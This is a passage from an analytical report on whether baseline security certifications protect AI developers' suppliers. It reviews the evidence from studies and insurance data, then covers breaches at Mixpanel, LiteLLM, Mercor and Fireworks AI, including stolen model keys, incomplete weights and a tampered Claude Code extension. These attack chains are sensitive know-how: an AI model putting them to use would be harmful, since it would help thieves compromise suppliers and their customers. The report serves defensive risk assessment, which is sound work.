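Such, Vidler and colleagues at Lancaster University assessed the controls in *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (2015), a study funded by the British government. They interviewed four small firms: a finance company, a specialist services firm, a web developer and a hotel business. They modelled each firm's network and drew 200 flaws at random from a public catalogue of those reported in 2013 and 2014. For each flaw, they worked out which firms used the affected product or a similar one, then judged whether the five controls would stop an attack exploiting the flaw. They did not attack live systems, because small firms rarely have spare machines and a test could have disrupted their work.

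The study covered only attacks that someone can launch over the internet, without a login, using public tools and little expertise. A later peer-reviewed version, *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019), focuses on the 137 flaws that applied to at least one of the four firms.

| Flaws considered | Stopped | Partly stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 in the sample | 131 (65.5%) | 61 (30.5%) | 8 (4%) |
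| The 137 that applied to at least one firm | 95 (69.3%) | 40 (29.2%) | 2 (1.5%) |

In 38 of the 40 partly stopped cases, the product's maker had not yet released a fix, so the firm would be exposed until it could install one. The two flaws that the controls could not stop were in products that nobody could repair, so the firm would have had to replace them.

The summary of the 2015 report gives a higher figure, more than 99%, by counting partly stopped flaws as stopped. But the controls fully or partly stopped only 135 of the 137 distinct flaws, or 98.5%, so the summary probably counts a flaw once for each firm that had it. *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), a study for the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, wrongly applies the 99% to all 200 flaws, of which the controls fully stopped only 131.

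The researchers also concluded that the firms would have stopped none of the attacks without the controls. They compared the full set of controls with no security at all, but three of the four firms already installed some updates automatically, and one of those three also ran antivirus software. Certification would therefore have improved the firms' security by less than the difference the researchers found.

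The study also gives every flaw equal weight, while real attackers use a few flaws constantly and ignore most of the others, so the share of flaws stopped does not measure the share of attacks stopped. A thief needs only one flaw that works. The web developer had the best result of the four, with 72% of its 116 applicable flaws fully stopped, but about 32 were still at least partly open.

Many attackers get in without exploiting a software flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three-Quarters of Firms Knowingly Ship Vulnerable Code* (2026) reports an estimate by the telecoms company Verizon that attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 31% of breaches over the past year, up from 20% a year earlier. The Lancaster study left out phishing, insiders and targeted attacks, so its results provide little evidence about most of the other 69%.

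The results also assume that firms follow the rules almost perfectly, especially on updates. In 2015, Such and colleagues calculated that updates helped against 87.5% of the flaws, but only just over half of the 17 small firms that answered their survey had a process for installing them. More recent figures on delays look bad but are easy to misread. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports data from Detectify, which sells security scanning, on 1,293 firms. Between 86% and 97% of the open flaws in the two most serious categories were more than 90 days old.

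Firms may still fix most serious flaws within 90 days. If a firm fixed 99 flaws within a week and forgot one for a year, 100% of its open flaws would be more than 90 days old. But a thief would use the forgotten flaw, so the Detectify data do show that the Lancaster assumption often fails in practice.

### Tracing real breaches backwards

Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) based *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* on successful attacks rather than a list of flaws. A company that manages security for other firms gave them confidential reports on 50 real incidents, 45 of which had enough detail to use. Most began with phishing or a software flaw.

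For each incident, one researcher drew a fault tree, a diagram that traces the damage back to the events that caused it, and marked each point where a control could have interrupted those events. A second researcher checked the diagram, and a third joined the discussion if the first two disagreed.

One of the trees describes a Black Basta ransomware attack in which intruders stole data and the victim's servers shut down. The incident report does not establish whether they got in through a phishing email or a flaw in a Windows tool. Malware protection might have stopped the phishing attack, and a prompt update might have fixed the flaw. Once inside, the intruders created new accounts and connected to other machines, which tighter account permissions and a firewall could have prevented.

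Across the 45 incidents, Badva and colleagues found that the five controls could have stopped most attacks at the start. If an attack got further, the victim often needed measures outside the scheme, including backups, staff awareness, logging and monitoring. For an AI developer's supplier, logging and monitoring matter more than backups, because backups can restore files encrypted by ransomware but can't undo the theft of the grading instructions.

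Updates were less prominent in this study than in the Lancaster one, as expected, because the Lancaster researchers sampled only software flaws, which updates exist to fix. The breach reports are closer to what happens to real firms, but all 45 attacks succeeded, so the study has no record of the attacks that similar firms repelled. The researchers also knew how each attack unfolded, which makes it easier to see where a control would have helped. Their results show where controls could have helped, but not how much a certificate reduces a firm's chance of a breach.

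### The insurance figures

The most quoted figure about Cyber Essentials is that certified organisations are 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. Feryal Clark, then the minister for cyber security, announced it in her speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* at the scheme's tenth anniversary event in October 2024. She said the government could now prove that the scheme improves security, but she attributed the figure only to "recent insurance data".

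Three weeks later, *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a blog post by Anne W, the NCSC's head of industry assurance, attributed it more specifically to the provider of the free cyber insurance that comes with certification. Both accounts compare certified organisations with uncertified ones, but neither gives the two claim rates, the number of organisations or the number of claims, or describes the uncertified group.

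Government Technology's *Ten years of Cyber Essentials* later presented the figure as research by "insurers" about organisations that implement the controls. This claim is broader than the NCSC's, which concerns certificate holders and one insurance provider. A firm can adopt the controls without getting a certificate.

The earlier figure was 80%. DSIT traces it to the NCSC's annual review for 2023, which used claims made in 2022, and says the uncertified organisations had the same insurance policy as the certified ones. This makes the comparison fairer, because both groups could claim for the same kinds of loss. But DSIT doesn't give claim rates or sample sizes here either, so it is unclear whether the rise from 80% to 92% reflects better security, a different comparison or chance.

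A few claims can change the result when the expected number is small. If an insurer expected ten claims from its certified customers and received one, it could report a 90% reduction, but two more claims would have made it 70%. With hundreds of expected claims, two more would barely change the percentage.

### How much selection could explain

Even with a large sample, certified firms may differ from other firms in ways the certificate did not cause. A firm that already takes security seriously is more likely to apply and to pass. The following numbers are invented to show how this could affect the claim rates.

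Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 certified and 1,000 uncertified firms for a year, and certification has no effect. A careful firm has a 1% chance of making a claim, and a careless firm has a 5% chance. Careful firms make up 80% of the certified group but only 30% of the uncertified group.

| Invented example | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Careful firms | 800 firms, 8 claims | 300 firms, 3 claims |
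| Careless firms | 200 firms, 10 claims | 700 firms, 35 claims |
| All firms | 18 claims | 38 claims |

The certified firms make 53% fewer claims, although certification did not make any of them safer.

Selection this strong would explain only part of the published gap. If the certified firms had made 92% fewer claims than the uncertified group, they would have made about 3 claims, compared with 18 without certification, so certification would have prevented 83% of their claims. With a published gap of 80%, the same calculation gives a real effect of 58%.

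Selection can also explain only a limited gap in claims. Even if every certified firm were careful and every uncertified firm careless, careless firms would have to claim 12.5 times as often as careful ones to produce a 92% gap with no effect from the certificate, and five times as often to produce an 80% gap. Carefulness alone might not make that much difference, but certified and uncertified firms may also differ in size, trade and how much data they hold.

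Certified firms may also be less likely to claim than firms that bought their own insurance. A firm that gets insurance free with its certificate may forget it is covered, while one that chose and paid for a policy probably remembers. The insurer would then receive fewer claims from certified firms even if both groups suffered the same number of attacks.

How much selection matters depends on the developer's decision. For a developer choosing between a certified and an uncertified labelling firm, a lower claim rate among certified firms is useful whatever the cause, because the certificate at least identifies the more careful firm. But if the developer wants to make all its existing suppliers get certified, only the effect of the certificate itself matters, because requiring a careless firm to get one does not make it careful in every other respect.

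### What the 2024 evaluation asked firms

DSIT commissioned Pye Tait Consulting to evaluate the scheme's impact in 2023. The consultants surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one. They also interviewed 33 of the certificate holders in depth and wrote three case studies.

They considered surveying firms before and after certification, which would have controlled for many of the differences between firms. But effects would have taken at least 12 months to appear, so they compared two groups instead, which was quicker.

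The certificate holders answered an online survey sent mainly by the scheme's operator and the bodies that had assessed them. Nobody knows how many received the link, so there is no response rate. For the uncertified group, the consultants telephoned 8,845 organisations, got 491 responses (6%), and collected the rest online. The consultants weighted this group to resemble the certificate holders in its mix of organisation sizes and UK nations, but did not match individual firms.

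The evaluation relies largely on what firms believed, because the consultants did not measure whether certified firms suffered fewer attacks. DSIT explains that attacks may be too rare to compare and that firms may not want to disclose them. Among certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, and 91% said the scheme had made them more confident of being protected in an attack.

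These figures are hard to use as evidence that certification protects firms, because uncertified firms expressed similarly high confidence in their own security. The consultants thought this was probably overconfidence. Uncertified firms were also less worried about an attack, rating their concern at 3.7 out of 10, compared with 5.8 among certificate holders. The scheme may have taught firms about the risks, or worried firms may have been more likely to join.

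Other answers suggest that the insurance figures suffer from selection bias. Certificate holders thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway, and 76% had taken precautions beyond those the scheme requires, which may partly explain their lower claim rate. But a comparison will understate the effect of the controls if some of the uncertified firms already have them. In a separate government survey that DSIT cites, 20% of businesses said they followed the controls in all five areas, far more than held a certificate.

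In the evaluation, 35% of certificate holders first got a certificate mainly because government contracts required it. Researchers could reduce the selection problem by comparing these firms' later claims or breaches with those of similar firms whose contracts did not require a certificate. Whether a firm had a certificate would then depend mostly on its contracts rather than its own enthusiasm.

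### The St James's Place partner firms

St James's Place, the wealth manager, began requiring Cyber Essentials Plus across its partner network in 2023. Matthew Smith, who runs its cyber security, said the network had since seen "around an 80 per cent reduction" in incidents, according to Government Technology. He attributed the fall to the controls and practices that came with certification.

This case is the most relevant to a developer considering imposing a baseline on its own suppliers. The partner firms did not simply choose whether to apply, so selection bias is less of a problem than in the insurance data. They also had to pass an outside test of their devices.

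However, the case has no control group, and similar firms outside the network may also have had fewer incidents over the same period. St James's Place may have introduced the requirement after an unusually bad year, in which case incidents would probably have fallen anyway. It may also have introduced training or new software at the same time. The published account doesn't define an incident or give the number before and after. A drop from 500 serious break-ins to 100 would be much stronger evidence than a drop from 50 suspicious emails to 10.

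Clark made the same claim more generally in her anniversary speech, saying that organisations have fewer incidents through third parties when they require those parties to have the certificate, but she gave no figures. Among the certificate holders in the 2024 evaluation, only 8% said they had noticed fewer incidents since using the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, and 57% said it was too difficult to judge.

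A large network could produce much better evidence by phasing in the requirement. It could choose at random which partner firms had to get certified in the first year, then compare them with the firms that had to do so a year later. New software, bad luck and attacks reported in newspapers would affect both groups alike.

Even then, serious breaches may be too rare to study. Suppose each firm has a 1% chance of a breach in a year and the controls cut that to 0.5%. A trial would need about 4,700 firms in each group for one year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A network of about 2,800 partners could study only more frequent events, such as stolen passwords. A developer with 50 suppliers cannot tell from its own breach record whether a baseline works, so it depends on evidence from insurers, governments and large networks.

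### Single controls, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2

For a small supplier that can afford only one improvement, the Lancaster results favour updates, which helped against far more flaws than any other control. Malware protection came last in the 2015 report, helping against only 10% of flaws. In the peer-reviewed paper, which considered only the flaws that applied to the four firms, Such and colleagues ranked access control last.

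Any ranking of controls depends on which attacks the researchers include. These researchers looked only at attacks that need no login, so access control had little chance to help, and neither ranking means that a firm can neglect its passwords. A study of attacks that use phished passwords would probably rank two-factor authentication near the top and updates near the bottom.

Axon and Erola (2021) analysed security practitioners' views on how much particular controls reduce an organisation's exposure, and explored how organisations deploy them. Practitioners may know, for example, that staff switch off an inconvenient control, which a study on paper would not show. But they rarely see what would have happened without a control, so their views, like RAND's attack scores, are informed opinion.

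The University of Oxford report *The Relative Effectiveness of widely used Risk Controls* concludes that nobody can yet scientifically or verifiably measure the value of complying with whole standards. It concentrates instead on the risk that remains after a firm applies each control. The report recommends more open collaboration between the groups that manage and insure these risks. Insurers know which customers made claims and auditors know which controls firms had in place, but each may lack the other's information.

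In the 2024 evaluation, 42% of the 53 organisations that held ISO/IEC 27001 certification but not Cyber Essentials said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. Firms choose their own controls under ISO/IEC 27001, so this doesn't mean that they broke its rules. The sample is small and the firms assessed themselves, but a developer still should not assume that a supplier with the longer and more expensive certificate has all the basic controls in place.

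The effect of SOC 2 is harder to measure because each supplier writes its own controls. A study that found fewer breaches among firms with SOC 2 reports could not show which controls were responsible. To find out, a researcher would need the contents of the reports, which suppliers usually share only in confidence.

### Thefts that leave no record

Insurance claims and incident counts include only the attacks that somebody notices. Victims notice ransomware because the criminals demand payment. A thief who copies model weights or a grading guide leaves the original in place and has good reason to avoid detection, so a supplier could have a developer's most valuable files stolen without making a claim or recording an incident.

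Better monitoring can make a firm look less secure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm suffers ten break-ins a year and notices two of them. After it tightens its controls and starts reading its logs, it suffers five and notices four. Its recorded break-ins have doubled even though the actual number has halved. A fall in recorded incidents is therefore more convincing if the firm's ability to detect them has stayed the same or improved.

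The evidence is weaker still for attacks by states. The Lancaster study excluded targeted attacks, and DSIT says the scheme is unsuited to more advanced attacks. Since states have many other routes to the weights, a fall in ordinary break-ins at a compute provider is weak evidence that a state is less likely to get in.

*Mind the security gap*, a dissertation from the University of Strathclyde, starts from high-profile cases in which attackers compromised British organisations that held Cyber Essentials certification. It investigates whether the controls, the scheme's requirements or the way firms set their scope could explain how a simple attack succeeded. The cases prove that certified organisations can be breached, but to find out whether certified firms suffer fewer breaches, a researcher would also need to know how many certified firms avoided one.

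### How often the basics are missing

A baseline can only help suppliers that don't already meet it, so its value depends partly on how many there are. Black Kite (2026) published a report on AI suppliers on 10 November. The company sells security ratings and continuous monitoring, which its report recommends, so it benefits if buyers worry about their suppliers.

Black Kite scanned 18,160 AI suppliers from the outside, without logging in to their systems. Hinton (2026), in *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws*, gives the main results:

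| What the scan found | Share of suppliers |
|---|---|
| Weak protection against forged emails in the supplier's name | 61.7% |
| At least one critical flaw without a fix installed, judging by the software's version | 34.2% |
| A flaw on the US government's list of those that attackers have used | 9.8% |
| Staff logins among records that malicious software had stolen | 6.8% |

Many of these suppliers are tiny. Nearly half of those with a known headcount have ten or fewer employees.

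The 34.2% figure probably overstates the share of suppliers a thief could break into through such a flaw. Black Kite reads a program's version number and looks up the known flaws in that version. Some suppliers fix a flaw without changing the version number, and others switch off the feature that contains it. Ferhat Dikbiyik, Black Kite's head of research, told Hinton that each finding was a "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole".

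Black Kite checked more closely for one flaw, Rapid Reset, which lets an attacker knock a service offline but does not expose data. Based on version numbers, 2,902 companies appeared to have the flaw. Black Kite then confirmed it at 963 and found the relevant feature switched off at 1,059, but could not check the other 880 because they sat behind services that prevented it. Fewer than half of the companies it could test were exposed. The published results count only the confirmed cases, but Dikbiyik did not describe a similar test for the other flaws. Without Rapid Reset, the share of suppliers with a flaw that attackers have used falls from 9.8% to 5.5%.

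An outside scan also can't detect many weaknesses, such as staff not using two-factor authentication, laptops missing the latest updates, or a former freelancer's account still being open. The true share of suppliers that lack at least one basic control could therefore be higher than any single figure in the table. Cyber Essentials doesn't cover the most common problem the scan found, weak protection against forged emails, so a supplier could pass despite this weakness.

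Stolen logins were more common at the kinds of supplier that work closely with customers' systems and data. Black Kite found them at 13.9% of data and labelling companies and 19.9% of cloud solution providers, compared with 4.1% of firms that develop models and platforms. The share also rose with firm size, from 1.7% of firms with ten or fewer employees to 60% of those with more than 1,000. Large firms have more computers to infect, and one stolen login is enough for a firm to count, so the higher rate doesn't show that their staff are less careful. Some of the stolen passwords may no longer work.

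A developer can use a scan like this to decide what to ask a supplier. If the scan flags an old version of a program, the supplier can show whether it has installed the fix. If the scan finds a stolen login, the supplier can say whether the account still exists, what it can access and whether anyone has used it since the theft.

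## Breach reports from AI suppliers, 2025 and 2026

Unlike an outside scan, a breach report describes a weakness that a thief actually used. Public reports from late 2025 and 2026 cover four suppliers of different kinds: Mixpanel, which analyses website traffic; LiteLLM, a software package; Mercor, a data contractor; and Fireworks AI, a compute provider. Most of the information comes from the breached firms and their customers, who know the facts best but also want to look careful. Criminals have a reason to exaggerate what they stole, since a larger theft puts more pressure on the victim to pay.

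### Mixpanel and OpenAI, November 2025

OpenAI used Mixpanel to study how people used the website where programmers manage their access to its models, so Mixpanel held users' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account numbers. The breach at Mixpanel did not expose any conversations, passwords, API keys or payment details, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025).

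Mixpanel blamed the breach on a text-message phishing campaign. The attacker got into part of Mixpanel's systems and exported a dataset that included the OpenAI records, but did not enter OpenAI's own systems. The direct loss was small, but a list of people who probably hold API keys is useful to anyone planning another attack. OpenAI warned users to expect convincing phishing messages.

Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November and told OpenAI that it was investigating. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November, and OpenAI published its notice the next day. Until OpenAI had the dataset, it could not be sure which users to warn.

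OpenAI's notice does not mention Mixpanel's security certifications, and no certification would have changed what data OpenAI chose to send. Sending less would have been the most reliable protection. An analytics firm can count visits using a random number for each user. If OpenAI had not shared the list that matches numbers to people, the thief would have got browser types and rough locations without names. Hardware security keys might also have stopped the intrusion if the attacker used a phished login.

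OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, started wider security reviews of its other suppliers and said it was raising the requirements for all of them.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is a free gateway library for sending requests to many companies' models. The package runs on customers' machines, so the firm that makes it does not need to hold their files. But those machines often store keys for several model providers, and malicious code in the package can read those keys.

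The attackers appear to have got in through Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws. LiteLLM's maintainers used Trivy when they built each release, and they traced the break-in to a compromised version. On 24 March 2026 the attackers used stolen publishing rights to upload two malicious releases to PyPI, the main public store for Python packages. The releases searched each machine for cloud credentials, passwords and other keys, and sent them to the attackers. The number of machines the releases reached is uncertain.

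Outside programmers reported the malicious code the same day, after it crashed a computer, and PyPI removed the releases within hours. The quick detection was partly luck, since better-written code could have gone unnoticed for longer.

LiteLLM's maker had advertised SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 certification, but the compliance firm it used has since faced allegations about its work. Even a sound certificate would be little evidence that a build process can resist a compromised scanner.

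The simplest control would have been to wait three days before installing any new release, which would have avoided both malicious ones. This delay fits within the 14-day update deadline in Cyber Essentials, but firms need an exception for fixes to vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. Checking for the project's usual build record, as with signed packages, might also have blocked the malicious releases. Customers could have reduced the damage by giving the gateway only the keys it needed.

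A gateway can also have ordinary flaws. In a separate case, Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant saw an attacker exploit one in a LiteLLM gateway, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026).

### Mercor, March and April 2026

Mercor's customers include several competing AI developers, so it holds material from their projects as well as its freelancers' personal details.

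At the end of March, about a week after the malicious releases appeared, Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM compromise. A group using the name Lapsus$ claimed to have taken 4 terabytes from Mercor, including source code, a database and recorded interviews. Mercor did not confirm that figure. How the attackers got from the malicious package to Mercor's files is not publicly established.

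| Question about Mercor | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Did the LiteLLM compromise affect Mercor? | Mercor confirmed it |
| Did thieves take 4 terabytes? | The attackers' claim; no public confirmation of the total |
| Did the files include source code and recorded interviews? | The attackers' claim |
| Did they include developers' grading instructions? | Not publicly established |

Even if the 4-terabyte total were accurate, it would be a poor measure of the harm to developers. Most of the data could be video, while 10,000 pages of grading guides, at 3,000 characters a page, would take up about 30 megabytes, less than a thousandth of one per cent of the total. A much smaller theft could therefore do a developer more damage if it included such guides.

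Meta reportedly paused its work with Mercor while it investigated the breach, and freelancers later sued Mercor. It is not clear which certificates Mercor held at the time.

If the thieves used credentials that the malicious package had collected, credentials that expire within hours would have given them less time. Separate storage and keys for each customer would have limited what they could reach with any one key. If the claim is true, monitoring outgoing traffic could also have detected the theft. Copying 4 terabytes in a week takes an average of about 53 megabits per second, which should stand out on many company networks. Theft of only the 30 megabytes of guides would be much harder to spot.

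### Fireworks AI, October 2026

Fireworks AI runs open models, whose weights anyone can download, for more than 10,000 customers and helps customers train their own versions. It held customers' billing records, training datasets, model weights and the keys to their other systems. Of the four suppliers, it is the most similar to the compute providers that frontier developers use.

On 6 October Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. The credentials gave access to environment variables, settings where programs often keep passwords and keys, for evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a security engineer's account of the firm's two bulletins, notes that Fireworks has not explained how the attacker first got the credentials.

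The second breach started at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The provider had a security incident on 23 October. The next day the attacker went through the provider to reach those machines and ran an unauthorised program on them, which exposed more customer data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites an unnamed person who said the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data. Fireworks has not confirmed that number.

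*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks detected the second intrusion on the day it happened and has seen no successful attack on its customer-facing systems since 25 October. In its first bulletin, on 9 October, Fireworks said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data. A month later, after an investigation with the security firm Palo Alto Networks, it reported that the attacker had reached all three in some form. When a supplier says early on that it has found no evidence of a loss, it often has not finished investigating.

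Fireworks AI had more certificates than most small suppliers could afford. In June 2026, four months before the breaches, its *data security* page listed a SOC 2 Type II report, ISO 27701 for privacy and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI management. The company had also announced an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. None of these documents rules out a breach, and they may not have covered the systems involved. The research machines may have been outside the service that management described to the SOC 2 auditor. If the report used the carve-out method, the auditor would not have tested the controls of the company that hosted them.

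How the attacker first got in is unknown, so nobody outside the investigation can say which control would have kept them out. Some controls would clearly have reduced the loss. A secrets vault can give one job a key that works for only a few minutes, so a thief who later reads the job's settings finds no working key. Customer data kept off development machines cannot leak through the host those machines run on. According to 杨, Fireworks' repairs included removing excess permissions, restricting the paths between networks and improving its logs. For some services, it also stopped customers from uploading or downloading datasets themselves.

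### Whether the Fireworks thieves took weights

The thieves reached some model weights. In its 9 November update, Fireworks reported that the October intrusions affected secrets, datasets and unfinished models for a limited set of accounts. Claims Journal quotes the last item as "incomplete models", while David and 杨 describe it as incomplete or unfinished model weights. Fireworks has not named the owners.

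"Incomplete" could mean a checkpoint from an unfinished training run or only some of the files of a finished model. A checkpoint from a run that is 90% finished may work nearly as well as the final model. A finished model with half its files missing would not run at all, although a thief could return for the rest. Fireworks' published description does not make clear which of these the attacker found, or whether the attacker copied the files or only opened them.

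The weights probably belonged to customised versions of open models, because Fireworks mainly offers those. If so, the thief could already have downloaded the original models, and the theft added only the results of the customer's own training. Those can still be worth stealing, but they are much less valuable than the weights of a closed frontier model.

### Uber, Notion and Cursor

Three customers traced incidents to Fireworks. David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three. The incidents show how one supplier can cause different kinds of loss, depending on what each customer gave it.

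Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks and put drivers' data in it. On 7 October an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driving licence details there. Uber's alerts did not fire, and alerts for failed logins or unknown accounts would not have caught the attacker because the credentials were valid. Gil's *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup* counts at least 7,870 affected people from notices in three US states. Uber has not published a national total.

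Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection immediately. On 13 October it established that the attacker had read its data, and on 10 November, 34 days after the theft, it filed notices with state authorities. Uber could have restricted the credentials to Fireworks' network addresses, which would block an attacker working from elsewhere but not one already inside Fireworks. An alert for unusually large reads would cover both cases.

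Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to sort customers' AI conversations into topics for a feature called Insights, and to run open models in its product. The thieves got Insights transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Most transcripts had no name or workspace number, but they contained whatever the user had typed, including any passwords.

Notion learned about the leak in stages, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*. Fireworks reported the unauthorised access on 2 November, 27 days after it discovered the first breach and 9 days after the second. Notion at first believed that only artificial test data was involved. It disconnected Fireworks and deleted its files there the next morning. On 6 November Fireworks said real customer records might have leaked, and the final list arrived on 8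 November.

Fireworks offers "zero data retention" by default for live requests, meaning it does not keep the prompts and answers. Fireworks found no evidence that the attackers had seen that traffic. But the policy doesn't cover stored files, and Notion had files stored at Fireworks for the Insights work. A developer that relies on such a promise should ask which services the promise excludes. Notion could have reduced the loss by removing passwords and keys from the transcripts before sending them, and by deleting each batch once Fireworks had sorted it.

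The longest chain of events affected Cursor, an AI coding company owned by SpaceX. It had given Fireworks a read-only key to a shared store of records from Cursor's coding assistant. Cursor said the attacker obtained this key from Fireworks (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*).

The records dated mostly from 2025 and came from users who had not turned on Cursor's privacy mode. Some still contained working credentials. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports Cursor's estimates that the exposed records came from fewer than 0.05% of users and the credentials from fewer than 0.01% of customers. The attacker used the credentials to get into several of Cursor's internal services and found old source code, support messages and more credentials there.

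Cursor noticed the strange activity, cancelled the Fireworks key and replaced the credentials it knew were exposed. But the attacker still had a credential that could change the files behind Cursor's extension marketplace, where programmers get add-ons. On 29 October the attacker used it to replace Anthropic's Claude Code extension with a malicious copy under the same name. The copy tried to install a backdoor that would let the attacker log in later, even if the user removed the extension.

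The malicious copy was available for about 11 hours. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reports that Cursor announced the problem the next day. Errors in the code and a lack of administrator rights stopped the backdoor on most Windows and Mac machines. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* dates the last malicious activity that Cursor detected to 1 November.

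The attacker reached Anthropic's users under Anthropic's name without compromising Anthropic's systems or its official extension. The attack did not depend on Fireworks being one of Anthropic's suppliers, and a review of direct suppliers would have missed the route.

Cursor had followed part of the usual advice on least privilege, since the key was read-only, but the files it opened contained credentials. Scanning for credentials and removing them before the dataset left the company would have stopped the breach at that point, and so would deleting the 2025 records that Fireworks no longer needed. At a later step, the marketplace could have checked that the extension was the exact file Anthropic had released.

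A supplier with many customers can also spread failures without any theft. In 2026, for example, reports linked failures in test environments to Irregular, an evaluation firm that works for several competing developers.

### What the thieves wanted, and how fast they moved

The Fireworks breaches were part of a wave of incidents at AI suppliers. The security firm Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that reported incidents in October and early November, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Wiz found no flaw common to all of them and not enough evidence to attribute the incidents to one group.

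In several cases the thieves wanted keys to AI models, which they could use or resell while the victim paid the bill. Security firms call this "LLMjacking". Fireworks linked its first breach to a criminal group in this trade (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Google's researchers described one reseller that charged about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models, when a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. Help Net Security reported that some victims ran up bills of $1 million before they shut the thieves out.

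A supplier can therefore lose a developer's training data to criminals who were looking for something else. This supports the case for a security baseline at ordinary suppliers. It also means a developer cannot assess the risk only by asking who would want its secrets.

Wiz followed two of the stolen keys. Someone tested each key with a single request within 30 minutes of its theft. The first key then received between 14 and 120 requests a day, probably to check that it still worked. Starting on the fourth day, the thieves sent about 800,000 requests in 30 hours, and about 90% succeeded. The second key had some restrictions. After seven days, it received about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours, and more than a million succeeded. Together, the two cases cost more than $100,000 at list prices.

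These times help in judging a supplier's promise to report breaches. Fireworks told Uber within three days, so if Uber's credentials had been misused on the same timetable as the first key, Uber could have cancelled them before the heavy use began. Notion's warning came at least nine days after a breach, too late for either key. A contract that allows a supplier 30 days to report would be of little use here.

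Short-lived keys protect the customer even when the supplier is slow to report a breach. A key that expires after an hour would still pass the thief's first test but would be useless by the fourth day. A spending limit caps the bill if the key stays valid. Neither measure would have protected data that the thief copied in the first hour.

### Theft of a frontier developer's weights

The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large panel of independent experts, found no confirmed theft of a frontier developer's weights as of December 2025. No confirmed case appears to have become public in the year since. The closest known case among these suppliers is the incomplete weights at Fireworks, but their owners are unnamed and no public information connects them to a closed frontier model.

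Breaches are distinct from leaks by people who had permission to hold the files. In 2023, the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model appeared online after Meta shared them with approved researchers. That leak required no break-in, and certifying Meta's own systems could not have prevented it.

The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened, since the victim might never notice. A developer that did notice might have no duty to tell the public. American state laws generally require companies to report the loss of certain personal details, such as driving licence numbers, but weights are not personal details. This helps explain why exact dates and victim counts are public for the Uber part of the Fireworks case, while the owners of the weights remain unknown.

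### The cases compared

| Case | What the supplier held | Way in | What was lost | Time to notice | Certificates | Control most likely to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Names, emails and browsing data of OpenAI users | Phishing by text message, according to Mixpanel | A dataset of those details; no API keys or conversations | Dataset given to OpenAI 16 days after discovery | Not named in OpenAI's notice | Random numbers in place of names and emails |
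| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Little itself, but its code ran beside customers' keys | A compromised security scanner, then stolen publishing rights | Credentials on machines that installed the releases; number uncertain | Public warning the same day | SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, with doubts about the compliance firm | A few days' delay before installing releases |
| Mercor, March and April 2026 | Freelancers' details and developers' project material | Linked to LiteLLM; later steps not public | Incident confirmed; 4 terabytes only claimed | Public confirmation about a week after the LiteLLM releases | Not clear | Short-lived credentials and separate storage for each customer |
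| Fireworks AI, 6 October 2026 | Customers' keys, datasets, weights and billing records | Internal credentials; how the attacker got them is unknown | Keys, billing data, some datasets and incomplete weights | Uber told 3 days after discovery | SOC 2 Type II; ISO 27001, 27701 and 42001 | A secrets vault; fewer credentials in shared data |
| Fireworks AI, 24 October 2026 | Customer data reachable from development machines | A breach at the cloud provider that hosted them | More customer data; tens of thousands of files, by one unnamed account | Notion told 9 days later, though its data may come from either breach | The same | No customer data on development machines |

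At least two of the four suppliers had advertised certificates, but this does not show that certificates fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 of 1,000 suppliers are certified and have a 1% chance of a breach each year, while the other 100 have a 2% chance. On average, 9 certified and 2 uncertified suppliers would suffer a breach each year. Certified suppliers would account for 82% of the breaches despite having half the risk. To tell whether certificates help, a researcher would need to know the breach rates of both certified and uncertified suppliers. There seems to be no public count of breaches at uncertified AI suppliers, and small firms without well-known customers may be the least likely to appear in the news.

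Case reports also omit the attacks that failed. If a labelling firm's hardware keys defeat a phishing attempt, the firm has no reason to announce it and may not notice it. Readers can't tell from the published reports whether the same password rules had stopped a hundred intruders at Fireworks before one got through, or none.

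## Tests of whether auditors and self-assessments can be trusted

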